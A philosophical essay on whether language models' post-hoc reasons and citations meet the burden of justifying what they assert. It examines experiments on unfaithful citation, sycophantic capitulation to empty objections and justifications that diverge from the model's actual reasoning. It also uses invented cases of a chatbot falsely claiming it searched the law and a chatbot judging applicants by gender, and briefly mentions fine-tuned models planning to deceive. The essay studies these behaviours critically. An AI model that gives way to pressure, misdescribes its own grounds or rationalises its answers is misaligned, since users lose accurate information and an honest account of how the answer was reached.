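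Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. This overstates the result, because 57% is the rate for one kind of altered document, not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. The passage that originally supported the statement also seems to have stayed in the input, so the model could have taken its answer from that passage and then cited the altered one as well. And "Emperor Penguin" looks more like support at the end of a passage about penguins than at the end of a random one.

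The experiment shows that this model often cited a document because it contained matching words, but not that the model's answer was already fixed. Wallat and colleagues call the test preliminary and say that finding out would require examining the model's internal states. They tested only one model, from 2024, so their figures may not apply to current search assistants.

But if a model already had its answer and then cited a page that supports it, the case for accepting the citation is that the user can check the claim just as well as if the model had relied on the page. A model that learned from its input that Berlin is the capital of Germany and a model that already knew it could write the same sentence with the same link. Brandom notes that a speaker who reports something in front of her can answer a challenge by telling the hearer to look for himself, and a link gives the user a similar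 opportunity. Historians also add references for things they have known for years, which is accepted practice.

The case against accepting the citation as a justification is that the model isn't passing on an entitlement it already had. When the student defers to the mathematician, she gives her hearer access to the authority on which her own claim rests. The historian also relied on a source when she learned the date, and her reference only replaces the one she has forgotten. But if the model guessed, it wasn't entitled to its answer, and finding a page that agrees doesn't change that.

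Citing a source found after the fact can mislead the user. Suppose that seven of the ten pages on a subject give one answer and three give another. A model that reads all ten before answering will probably give the majority's answer. A model that has already guessed the other answer, and looks only for support, will find one of the three. In both cases, the user sees a single link to a page that supports the claim. She can check what the page contains, but not whether the model ignored seven pages that contradict it. Schwartz's requests had the same fault, since he asked ChatGPT for cases in which bankruptcy *had* stopped the clock.

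The value of an added source therefore depends on the question. On the truth reading, a page that contains a proof or states an undisputed fact meets the burden as well as a source the model used. When sources conflict, a page the model found by searching for agreement is much weaker evidence than one that helped it decide. In both cases the model is offering a new reason rather than deferring, and its wording should make that clear. "This page agrees" would be accurate, but "according to this page" suggests that the answer came from there.

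Wallat and colleagues think that a faithful model that answers from what it learned in training should cite itself or give no citation. But a link gives the user an easy way to check the claim, so it seems better to keep it and describe it correctly. The model could also search again, read pages that contradict the claim as well as those that support it, and base a new answer on all of them. It would then be entitled to defer to those pages, much as the SEC could act on its new reasons once it had made a new decision.

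### Sources that shaped the answer

A model that cites a supporting document it actually used comes closest to a person who defers properly. Wallat and colleagues suggest two signs that a model used the document it cites. If someone changes the relevant information in the document, the model should change its answer or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. In the example about Gabby, a researcher could change "three months" to "five months" in the cited page and check whether the model's answer changes.

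But a model that repeats whatever it reads would pass the first of these tests, so using a source matters only if the source is reliable. The user needs some reason to trust the page, and a reductionist would accept another page's recommendation only if her trust in it rested on something other than testimony. The model's choice of the page is a reason to trust the page only if the user knows that the model chooses well. Magnus doubts that she could learn this from a single figure, because a chatbot's reliability varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and its developers may change the chatbot between conversations.

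Philosophers also disagree about whether a model can pass on knowledge by giving its word. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that it can't. On his view, people who share knowledge by asserting things show each other a kind of respect by taking account of what the other person wants to find out, and we owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us. He thinks we don't owe it to present-day language models, and concludes that they don't show it to us and so can't make assertions. He also presents the opposing view by quoting Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer plays the same message over the same loudspeaker.

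This dispute matters much less for deferral when the model names a source it used. A user who doubts the claim can take her challenge to whoever wrote the cited page, whether the model asserted the claim or only relayed it. Similarly, a passenger who doubts an announcement about her flight would ask the airline, not the loudspeaker. When a model answers from training and names no source, the user has no author to ask, so it matters more whether the model itself can answer for the claim.

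Brandom thinks that to assert something, a speaker must be able to tell what would justify it. His example is a parrot trained to say "It's getting warmer" whenever the temperature passes 80 degrees. The parrot is reliable, but it can't tell a justification of its remark from an argument against it, so it doesn't assert anything. When Command R+ cited a passage because someone had added "Emperor Penguin" to the end, it failed to distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that merely contains the same words, which a user can do by reading the passage.

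## Whether a model gives up the claim when its reason fails

A user who finds that a cited passage doesn't support the claim can tell the model so. The model's next reply shows whether the claim depends on the reason, which the answer and the reason alone could not show. Leite expects speakers to give up a claim, hedge it or look for better support when their reason for it fails. A user can check whether a model does this in one conversation, without access to its internals.

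### Refuting a reason to see what happens to the claim

We can call this the *refuted-reason test*:

1. Ask a question and get a claim.
2. Ask how the model knows and get a reason.
3. Show that the reason is false or doesn't support the claim.
4. Ask the original question again.

Suppose a model says that 3,599 isn't prime because 7 divides it. The user points out that 7 × 514 is 3,598, which leaves a remainder of 1. The claim is still true, but the model has lost the only support it offered. Most of its possible responses have more than one explanation:

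| What the model does | Explanation if the claim depended on the reason | Explanation if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the claim back | It has nothing else to rest the claim on | It gives in to any objection |
| Hedges | It has lowered its confidence to match its remaining support | It avoids committing itself either way |
| Keeps the claim and gives a better reason, such as 59 × 61 | It looked again and found real support | It would have found a reason for that answer whatever the user said |

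If it admits the mistake and repeats the claim with no new support, the claim probably never depended on the reason it gave.

A model's response is hardest to interpret when it keeps its claim but gives a new reason. On the truth reading, the factors 59 and 61 fully justify the claim, even if the model's first reason was nonsense. A false claim is a better test of whether a model is rationalising, because there is no good reason for it to find. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,677 is prime and cited 13 × 745. If a user had refuted that product and the model had offered another pair of factors, and then another, its answer would clearly not have depended on any of them.

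Taking the claim back is also ambiguous, so the test needs a comparison. In a second set of conversations, the user objects just as firmly but refutes nothing. We can then calculate how much the refutation itself matters:

share of claims given up after a refutation − share given up after an empty objection

A model scores zero if it always gives up its claims or never does, because in either case whether it keeps a claim doesn't depend on whether its reason fails. We should count separately the cases where a model finds a better reason, because that is a proper response even though the model keeps its claim.

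The test gives evidence about whether a model is committed to its reason now, but not about whether it was justified in making the claim originally. A model that guessed, found 59 × 61 when the user asked, and was then willing to give up its claim if that product was wrong would pass.

### A conversation about banning AI companions

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried something close to this test on Claude Sonnet in November 2025, asking whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude replied that a ban seemed disproportionate and recommended regulation, such as age limits and data protection. One of its premises was that AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort". Muhammad reads the answer as a set of commitments in Brandom's sense, so if that premise fails, the conclusion should lose some of its support.

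He then asked Claude to reconsider in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude called these serious concerns but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps rather than ban them. Muhammad objects that it didn't explain why exploiting lonely people calls for regulation instead of a ban. It also didn't revisit its premise that adults should be free to choose their relationships, although manipulation would undermine that choice.

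In the last prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies show that AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude agreed that this would create "significant tension" with its earlier claims, and that its opposition to a ban would weaken if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise her view but did not clearly revise its own.

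This is weak evidence. It comes from one conversation with one model, reported in an undergraduate philosophy journal, and Muhammad did not run a comparison conversation in which he objected without new evidence. He accepts that his test is narrow and his standard strict.

The last prompt wasn't a clear refutation either. Claude had no reason to think that the studies existed, and "if they showed that, I would reconsider" is a sensible reply to a stipulation. Long-term harm also doesn't rule out genuine comfort, since something can comfort people and leave them worse off. Claude did hedge, by replacing a flat rejection of bans with a conditional one.

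Still, Muhammad has identified a way a model can fail the test, which is to discuss withdrawing its claim so thoughtfully that the user assumes it has done so. The user can check by asking whether the model still makes the claim.

Muhammad anticipates the objection that people would do no better. He replies that others can hold a person to what she said and expect her to stick to any revision. He thinks Claude has no such lasting commitments and that its readers supply the continuity. Within a conversation this is too strong, because the transcript is part of the input to every later reply and the user can quote it. But he is right about what happens after the conversation ends. A person who learns that 13 × 745 is 9,685 won't give the wrong answer as a reason the next day. Refuting a model's reason doesn't change its weights, so another user may get the same bad reason unless the product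 carries notes between conversations.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, questioned nine models about their reasons on a larger scale, using 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. For each verdict, they separated the reasoning the model wrote beforehand from the justification it then gave the reader. Another model identified the type of argument in each text, such as an argument from consequences, and wrote critical questions that apply to that type. The model that gave the verdict answered them, and two judge models scored whether its answers were believable, relevant and sufficient.

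The models mostly defended themselves well, but they defended their earlier reasoning better than their justifications on every criterion and in every model for which the researchers could score both. The justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning in at least 20% of the dilemmas, with the share varying by model. This suggests that the reasons a model writes for a reader are somewhat weaker support than those it writes while deciding.

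The comparison is imperfect because Claude and Gemini provide only summaries of their reasoning. The judges were language models, although they agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the disagreements. The questions also probed the reasons without refuting them, so the study shows how well models defend their reasons but not what they do when a defence is impossible.

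### Giving way to an objection that says nothing new

Many experiments test the comparison case, in which the user objects without refuting anything. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user *sycophancy*. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), researchers pushed back on the answers of two small models, sometimes with a plain "Are you sure?" and sometimes by appealing to authority, emotion or other people's opinions. When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When the first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

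*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar result for short factual questions. Empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers, but neither challenging a wrong answer nor asking again corrected it.

The most capable current models vary much more. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and counted only the difference, so that they didn't mistake inconsistency for giving way.

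On 240 short moral cases, an objection that asserted the opposite verdict moved GPT-5 mini's answers by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that asserted no verdict moved them by 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved more under the mild challenge (21.7 points) than under the opposite verdict (13.1). Claude Opus 5 didn't give way to either. Across the models, the two kinds of objection produced almost unrelated rankings (an average correlation of −0.01).

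The cases have no agreed right answer, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Models also gave way far more often when they were undecided. Huang and Zhang had asked each model the same question 21 times beforehand, and the effect of an objection was 37 to 40 points larger where at least four answers had differed from the rest than where all 21 had agreed. A speaker who might have said the opposite earlier has little to defend, so giving way may be the honest response. But for the three models that the opposite verdict moved most, about half of the total effect came from cases where all 21 earlier answers had agreed.

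### Why giving way counts against a stated reason

Suppose a model claims that 3,599 is not prime because it equals 59 × 61, and the user replies only "I don't think that's right." If the model then says that 3,599 is prime, it has dropped the claim even though the reason still holds. So the claim can't have depended on the multiplication. The same is true if the model keeps the claim after the user finds a mistake in the multiplication. In either case, the user can't hold the model to its reason, because refuting or confirming the reason makes no difference to what the model claims.

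Henselmans and colleagues cite the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who argue that a dialogue becomes pointless when an arguer keeps hedging or never retracts, however strong the counterargument. The researchers therefore scored the stability of a model's position separately and didn't count instability as a failure, since changing one's mind under questioning can be legitimate.

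A model that responds to a user's doubt with "I'm no longer sure" breaks no rule of assertion, but it gives up a good reason without finding anything wrong with it. Switching to "3,599 is prime" is worse, because the model must also justify this new claim, and the user's doubt doesn't support it.

Huang and Zhang also tested whether a model's own reasons help it stand by a verdict. They replaced its earlier reply with either the verdict alone or the verdict and a rationale that the same model had written. When the user then asserted the opposite, the rationale reduced the effect of that assertion by an average of only 3.1 points across nine models. A passage of the same length that claimed careful deliberation but gave no argument produced much of the same reduction. If the verdict had rested on the rationale, we would expect its argument to matter more than its length.

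### Telling evidence from pressure

A model that never changed its mind would resist every empty objection, so a good test must also include objections it should accept. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open-weight models with both kinds. After a correct answer, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" After a wrong answer, the model was given a note with evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion.

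| Model | Abandoned a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user gave the same evidence as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models abandoned correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given good evidence. Qwen3 came closest to changing its answers for the right reasons, but it still ignored the reference note nearly half the time. All four models were less responsive when the evidence was presented as the user's opinion, as it usually is in conversation.

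Training a model not to give way can also make it ignore evidence. Ma and colleagues trained the larger Llama model on examples of standing firm. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, by about 50 points. Training it to stand firm and to correct its mistakes at the same time helped only partly. The researchers found that many of the same parts of the network drive both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one without the other.

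Some models respond to a challenge by checking their work. Huang and Zhang asked six models to follow a small program through many rounds and say whether a number had passed a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when nobody objected, but in 70–91% of replies to four of the six politely worded objections. Between 85% and 94% of these recalculated replies ended with the right answer. After a mild challenge, the model was 65 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

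Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new calculation. When the user asserted the opposite, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only how often the two models changed their answers would hide this difference.

These results are consistent with the finding that empty challenges rarely repair factual mistakes. Asking "Are you sure?" is useful when a model can redo a calculation, as with 3,599, but it won't help if the model never learned the date in question, such as a composer's birthday.

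In another experiment, Huang and Zhang came close to testing whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 drops an answer because its support is bad. On 21 problems, they replaced the model's earlier reply with a complete derivation that was either correct or had an error planted in one round, leading to a wrong answer. The user then challenged the answer without pointing to the error. Under one such challenge, the model gave up the wrong answer in 57% of replies and the right answer in 6%. Under another, the figures were 38% and 4%.

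A speaker who stands by a derivation only as long as it holds up would behave like this. But the model gave up a wrong answer less readily when it came with a flawed derivation than when it stood alone. On fresh problems, the researchers could no longer clearly show that a correct derivation helped the model keep its answer. The experiment also doesn't show how the model treats its own reasons, because the researchers wrote the derivations.

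Models may be easier to mislead when they can't check an argument by calculating. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible arguments for wrong ones. The models were more likely to abandon the correct answer on topics such as moral disputes and professional law than on mathematics.

### Whether passing the test would show commitment

Some philosophers think that no result of the test could show that a model is committed to anything. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a model's output only prompts *people* to keep score, in Brandom's sense of tracking what each speaker is committed and entitled to. He says that speakers can undertake commitments only if they have a place in a practice where others can challenge and penalise them, and where they bear the consequences of losing their entitlement. Because this is a matter of standing rather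 than behaviour, he thinks no behavioural evidence can establish it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a standing.

If Fenoglio is right, a perfect score wouldn't make a model's reasons its own, but Muhammad's transcript would also lose its force, since failure is behaviour too. The test would still be useful, because a user deciding whether to rely on an answer benefits from a model whose claims change when their support fails, whether or not the reasons are the model's own.

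A more radical position is that models can't perform speech acts, such as asserting and promising, and so have no claims to withdraw. One argument, which draws on Kant, is that speaking is a kind of action, action requires intentions, and a model has no goals except those that people gave it. On this view, if a chatbot calls 3,599 prime, we can ask whether it malfunctioned, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was working properly and chose to mislead us. Henselmans and colleagues cite research that challenges this, in which models fine-tuned on harmful behaviour wrote out plans to deceive. A defender can reply that the fine-tuning supplied the goal, but must then explain why training differs from upbringing, which supplies many of people's goals. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) also concludes that models can't perform speech acts, arguing that they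 can't understand causes and therefore can't understand other minds.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility. A broader notion might require only that a speaker respond properly when its claims are challenged, which the refuted-reason test measures. This notion would leave out the blame and penalties that matter to Fenoglio.

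Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask which norms of rationality apply to models. A toaster can't be irrational, because none apply to it. They think the same is generally true of a model trained only to predict text, because its internal states are supposed to match the text, whether or not the text is true. Training a model to be truthful can make truth the standard for those states, and then they may count as beliefs. Contradictory beliefs would be a fault in such a model, as they are in a person.

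If so, GPT-4 was at fault for citing 13 × 745 in one conversation and denying in another that 13 divides 9,677, provided that both replies expressed beliefs. But coherence doesn't require a model to drop a claim when the reason for it fails. "9,677 isn't prime" and "13 doesn't divide 9,677" are consistent, and a speaker who accepts both has only lost her support for the first. If she still holds the first claim, she violates a different norm, one about revising beliefs in response to evidence.

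Hofweber and colleagues think that norms of this kind don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive the world. The changes of belief they discuss are ones that developers make by editing or retraining a model, so they aren't the model's response to reasons. In a conversation, by contrast, nobody edits the weights when a user points out that 13 × 745 is 9,685. The model receives this information much as people get evidence from each other. If that counts as evidence, there is a case for applying norms of revision to the model's replies. Otherwise, a model that keeps a claim after losing its only reason isn't irrational, though a person who did the same would be.

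## Arguments that after-the-fact reasons do or do not meet the burden

A model that gives up a claim when its reason fails is treating the reason as support from then on. This leaves open whether giving the reason met the burden when the user asked for it. The two readings of the burden lead to opposite answers, by what we can call the *truth argument* and the *entitlement argument*.

### The truth argument

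1. An asserter who faces a legitimate challenge must show that what she asserted is true.
2. A sound reason shows that a claim is true, whatever the reason's origin.
3. So an asserter who gives a sound reason meets her burden, even if she found the reason after making the claim.

A reason is sound here if it is true and enough to settle the question. The equation 59 × 61 = 3,599 is sound whether a model worked it out before or after answering.

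The claim that an asserter must show that her assertion is true is close to Marsili's definition of the burden. Shapiro's version of the duty also supports the argument, because it requires an asserter to respond to challenges for as long as she doesn't retract. Anything she finds while the assertion stands can therefore help her meet the duty. A shop that guarantees a kettle for two years can likewise honour the guarantee with a part it ordered after the kettle broke. Shapiro warns against taking the comparison with guarantees too far, because an asserter who turns out to be wrong needn't compensate anyone, but that difference has nothing to do with when she finds her reasons.

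An opponent could also object that Marsili's standard for a satisfying answer mentions only truth. Someone who asks "Do you really know that?" is questioning the speaker's grounds as well as the truth of her claim, so she could meet the standard without addressing her grounds.

It is hard to deny that a sound reason like the multiplication works whatever its origin. But hearers can't always tell whether a reason is sound, and when they can't, its origin may be the best evidence they have.

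### The entitlement argument

1. An asserter who faces a legitimate challenge must show that she was entitled to make the assertion when she made it.
2. Whether she was entitled to make it depends on her operative grounds.
3. A reason that she gives afterwards need not state those grounds.
4. So giving such a reason doesn't by itself meet her burden.

People rely on most assertions without challenging them, which is one reason to favour this reading. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to explain what goes wrong when a model's wording is stronger than its backing. An assertion permits readers to use the claim as a premise, and nobody holds the model responsible for the further conclusions they draw from it. If someone crosses 3,599 off a list of primes because a chatbot told her to, she depends on the chatbot having had good grounds at the time, and a proof it would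 have found if she had asked does not help her.

This is a good reason not to make claims without grounds, but it doesn't follow that a challenged speaker must show she had them. Shapiro thinks commitment accounts have an advantage because they explain assertion by what follows from it, and so don't need to specify what makes an assertion correct or incorrect. The entitlement argument has to add a rule about when people may assert something and connect it to what they are obliged to do afterwards.

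Marsili mentions some philosophers, including Alston, who think the obligations that follow from an assertion reduce to the rules for making one. But on Alston's rule, as Shapiro describes it, an assertion is out of order unless the proposition is *true*. To show that she had followed this rule, a challenged speaker would only have to show that her claim is true, as in the truth argument. The entitlement argument needs something closer to the rule proposed by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, that an assertion is incorrect unless the speaker *knows* it to be true, so that a guesser breaks the rule even when she is right.

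The claim that entitlement depends on the speaker's actual grounds is also too strong if Leite is right that a belief can be justified without having any particular basis. The claim is more convincing when those grounds were bad, for example when the speaker calls every large number composite out of habit.

Even if we accept all its premises, the entitlement argument shows only that a user can't assume a later reason meets the burden. It leaves open that some later reasons do, since a later reason may state the ground the model relied on. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations carry some information about how the models decide, though far from all of it.

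### Testing both arguments on three cases

If a model that guessed about 3,599 gives the factors when a user asks "Is that true?", its reply answers the question completely. The truth argument is right here, and the user loses nothing if she never learns about the guess. But if she has fifty more numbers to classify and wants to know whether she can rely on the model's answers without proof, a proof for one number is little help. She needs to know how the model arrived at its first answer, which the proof may leave out according to the entitlement argument.

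The next two cases are invented. In the first, a tenant asks a chatbot whether she must pay for ordinary wear to a carpet. The chatbot says no. When she asks how it knows, it replies, "I checked the law reports" (published court decisions), but it had not run any search.

The chatbot may be right about the carpet, but its reply, "I checked," is itself a false assertion about what it did. The reply fails under the truth argument, because a false reason isn't sound, and the entitlement argument rejects it too. The reason in the 3,599 case is about the number, so it can be true even if it played no part in the answer, but "I checked" is about the speaker and is false if it misdescribes her grounds.

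The reply also does more damage than a bad argument about carpets would, because a tenant can consider whether an argument makes sense, but has less reason to look for herself if she hears that somebody has checked. A lawyer who said the same thing knowing that she hadn't looked would be lying. Marsili notes that philosophers generally treat the possibility of lying as a sign that a speaker is asserting something. The tenant is misled whether or not a chatbot can lie.

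The burden of justification also applies to the false reply, so the tenant can ask which decisions the chatbot read. A search at that point could support the original claim, but "I checked" would still be false. The chatbot would have to withdraw that statement and say something like "I hadn't checked. I have now, and these two decisions support what I said." This kind of falsehood is at least easy to detect, because a log of the session shows whether a search took place. It is harder to find out whether a network had worked out the factors 59 and 61 before it said "No".

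In the other invented case, an employer asks a chatbot whether to interview Maria Keller for a job managing a warehouse. The chatbot advises against it because she has led a team for only two years. The employer changes only the name on the application, to Martin Keller, and asks again in a new conversation. The chatbot recommends an interview. The employer repeats the test many times to rule out chance and gets the same two answers.

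The chatbot's reason about Maria is true, since she has led a team for only two years. But so has Martin, so it can't explain why the chatbot treated them differently. Whether the reason is still sound depends on the job. If the advertisement requires three years, Maria doesn't qualify, and the chatbot's mistake was to recommend Martin. If experience is one consideration among many, whether she deserves an interview depends on the whole application, which the employer wanted the chatbot to weigh. A true remark about one consideration doesn't replace that weighing, and the change of name shows that something else affected the decision.

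So the truth argument fails here even if the chatbot is sincere, because it needs a reason that settles the question, and in matters of judgment there often isn't one that fits in a sentence. The hearer has to rely on how the speaker weighed the considerations, just as a patient relies on a doctor who says that a mole is harmless. Drawing on earlier work, Henselmans and colleagues distinguish reaching appropriate moral verdicts from reaching them because of morally relevant considerations. If the employer has stronger applicants, the chatbot might do the first in Maria's case without doing the second.

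Their study of moral dilemmas shows how the type of argument can shift between deciding and explaining, though it doesn't test changes of name. About 8% of the reasoning that models wrote before a verdict argued mainly from consequences, compared with about 16% of the justifications they then gave the reader. The share that weighed actions against values fell from about 72% to 67%. The researchers suggest that models recast their reasoning in whatever form is easiest to defend in a short text. They warn that anyone who evaluated only the justifications could overestimate how much the models' reasoning relied on consequences. An employer who reads only the chatbot's explanation may similarly overestimate how much the chatbot relied on experience.

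Commitment accounts explain what a speaker owes to the people who can challenge an assertion. Maria has the most at stake, but she wasn't part of the conversation and never heard the chatbot's assertion. Henselmans and colleagues draw on a different tradition, associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which requires people to justify a decision to those it affects and to let them contest it. Maria would want to know whether the chatbot would have rejected a man with her record. The remark about experience doesn't answer that question, and it makes her less likely to ask.

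The verdicts depend on what the hearer asks:

| Challenge | "It equals 59 × 61" | "I checked the law reports" | "She has only two years' experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is that true?" | Settles the question | Gives no support, because it is false | Settles it only if the job strictly requires more |
| "Do you really know that?" | Shows that the model can back the claim now, but not that it could before | Claims knowledge from a search that never happened | Doesn't show that the model weighed the application properly |
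| "What makes you think that?" | Correct only if the factors led to the answer | False | Leaves out what made the difference |

The truth argument is right about the question "Is that true?", and the entitlement argument is closer to right about "What makes you think that?" But people who are guessing have to answer the second question too, so a speaker who answers it wrongly hasn't failed in a duty specific to assertion. She has said something false about herself, but her claim may still be well supported.

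The two arguments conflict when a hearer asks "Do you really know that?" or the more common "How do you know?" In these cases, the truth argument is stronger if the hearer can check the reason, and the entitlement argument is stronger if she has to trust the speaker's judgment.

### How much a convincing argument is worth

The truth argument assumes that the reason is sound, but a user usually knows only that it sounds convincing. The *evidential objection* is that if a model can produce a convincing argument for almost anything, such an argument is weak evidence for its conclusion, even when it is sound.

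Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims on a subject and 70% of them are true. A user who knows this and nothing else should give any one claim a probability of 0.70. She then asks for reasons. The model argues convincingly for 95% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones:

- 95% of the 700 true claims is 665;
- 80% of the 300 false claims is 240;
- so 665 of the 905 claims with convincing arguments are true, or about 73%.

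A convincing argument should raise her confidence only from 0.70 to about 0.73. In the rare cases where the model can't argue convincingly, her confidence should drop to about 0.37, because only 35 of the 95 such claims are true.

Now suppose she can check the arguments, and that only 5% of the false claims pass, while 95% of the true ones still do. That leaves 665 true claims and 15 false ones, so her confidence in a claim that passes should rise to about 0.98. The model produces its arguments the same way as before, and they may all be after-the-fact reasons, but a false claim is now much less likely to have an argument that she accepts.

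An argument's value as evidence depends on how often true claims get such an argument, divided by how often false claims do. If this ratio were 1, the argument would be worthless as evidence, however persuasive it was. Without checking, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. With checking, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19.

The 80% figure may be plausible. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which leading language models were more persuasive than expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to win. Skill at persuasion makes both true and false claims easier to defend, so it can move the ratio towards 1.

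Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports a related argument by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who doesn't want to receive philosophical emails written by AI and thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions. He says that an expert's having written a text is itself evidence that its view is worth thinking about, which he calls "evidence about evidence". He says we could judge an argument entirely on its face in a simple world, but in the actual world, who produced it affects how seriously we should take it.

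Schwitzgebel's argument is about which views deserve attention, given that readers can't examine everything. It is less useful against a short argument that the reader can check completely. A user who multiplies 59 by 61 and gets 3,599 no longer needs to consider who suggested that answer. Schwitzgebel's argument does matter for a ten-page legal analysis, where the user might check two steps and take the rest on trust.

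A defender of the truth argument can reply that these points concern how confident the hearer should be, while the burden concerns what the speaker must do. On this view, a model that gives a sound argument has met the burden, even though it could also have argued for a falsehood. The same is true of a barrister who is paid to argue either side.

The reply only partly succeeds. Marsili requires a response to settle the matter by standards that the people in the conversation accept. A user who knows that the model argues almost as well for false claims as for true ones shouldn't consider the matter settled by an argument she can't check. So the premise that a sound reason shows a claim to be true, whatever the reason's origin, holds only when the hearer can check the reason or has independent grounds for trusting it. We treat a barrister's speech the same way, which is why courts examine the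 evidence and hear the other side.

A faithful report of the grounds a model actually relied on is valuable for a different reason. It helps people judge how reliable the answer is. If the chatbot had told the tenant that it was going on a general impression of the law, this wouldn't have been an argument for its answer about the carpet, but it would have given her a better idea of how likely the answer was to be right before she weighed any arguments. An honest admission that it was guessing can be more useful to her than an excellent argument she can't check.

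### Failing the burden and never having it

If a model's reasons fall short, it may have failed to meet a burden it had, or it may never have had one. A liar has no good reasons for her claim and a dogmatist refuses to give any, but both have asserted something, and we criticise them because they owe a justification they don't provide.

Marsili's discussion of excuses shows the difference between failing to meet a burden and not having one. Johannes collects his grandmother from the station every Friday, but one week a careless driver crashes into him and he doesn't arrive. We excuse him, but only because collecting her was his responsibility. A stranger who wasn't at the station needs no excuse. Someone might defend a chatbot by saying that it can't help inventing reasons. If they mean this as an excuse, they accept that the chatbot had a burden and failed to meet it for a forgivable reason.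 If they mean that nobody should expect a chatbot to justify anything, it needs no excuse.

A speaker's inability ever to meet the burden might show that the speaker never had it, though a single failure would not. A recording that announces a train can never give grounds for the announcement, so it makes no sense to blame it for not giving them. This is a problem for anyone who combines the entitlement argument with the fresh-text view. If answering a challenge always means reporting one's operative grounds, and a model can do that only by luck, then the model seems to be in the same position as the recording, and the critic can't also fault it for failing to meet the burden.

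The critic could respond by dropping the word "never", which the experiments don't support, since Lindsey and others found that models can sometimes, though unreliably, report on their own earlier processing. A speaker can also meet the burden without reporting any grounds, by withdrawing the claim. A model that has no idea why it called 3,599 composite can still say so and take the claim back. A speaker who can't identify their grounds therefore still has the burden and can still meet it.

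Some philosophers think chatbots don't bear the burden, for reasons unrelated to whether they can access their grounds. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They think a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model trained further to be correct, or to stick to its sources, may meet that requirement, but they argue that such a model still can't be sanctioned.

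According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker is open to sanctions only if other people keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to what people think of its answers. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to believe that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They suggest that this would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

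Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of the thermometer's credibility and it responds to the presses, but it seems wrong to say it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it.

If they are right, chatbots don't make assertions, so one that invents reasons hasn't failed as an asserter. But their requirement concerns sanctions, which are part of what Marsili calls accountability. A chatbot might be like his competitive debater, with a duty to support what it says but no sanctions for being wrong.

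That comparison would favour the truth argument. People judge a debater's arguments by whether they are good, not by whether they convinced her, because everyone knows she was assigned her side. But the comparison depends on that shared knowledge. A user who asks a chatbot about a carpet thinks she is getting information, so a chatbot with the debater's status would have to make clear that it is only offering the best case for an answer, with something like the disclaimer that Sarkar recommends.

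Williams and Bayne draw a different lesson from Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions. They say that a chatbot that meets some of them and not others partly has the capacity to assert, which they call proto-assertion. They compare this with learning to walk. A child who can take a few hesitant steps isn't clearly a walker, but she isn't a non-walker either. The same goes for a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. Her grasp of words, other people's minds and the rules of conversation is incomplete, and Williams and Bayne see no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for her. Yet she can learn when a carer tells her that the animal in her book is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur.

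They also respond to the comparison with a thermometer. A thermometer can't defend its readings, switch between asserting and asking, or understand its output in any robust sense. They say that if we imagine adding those abilities one at a time, we become less sure that it isn't even a proto-asserter.

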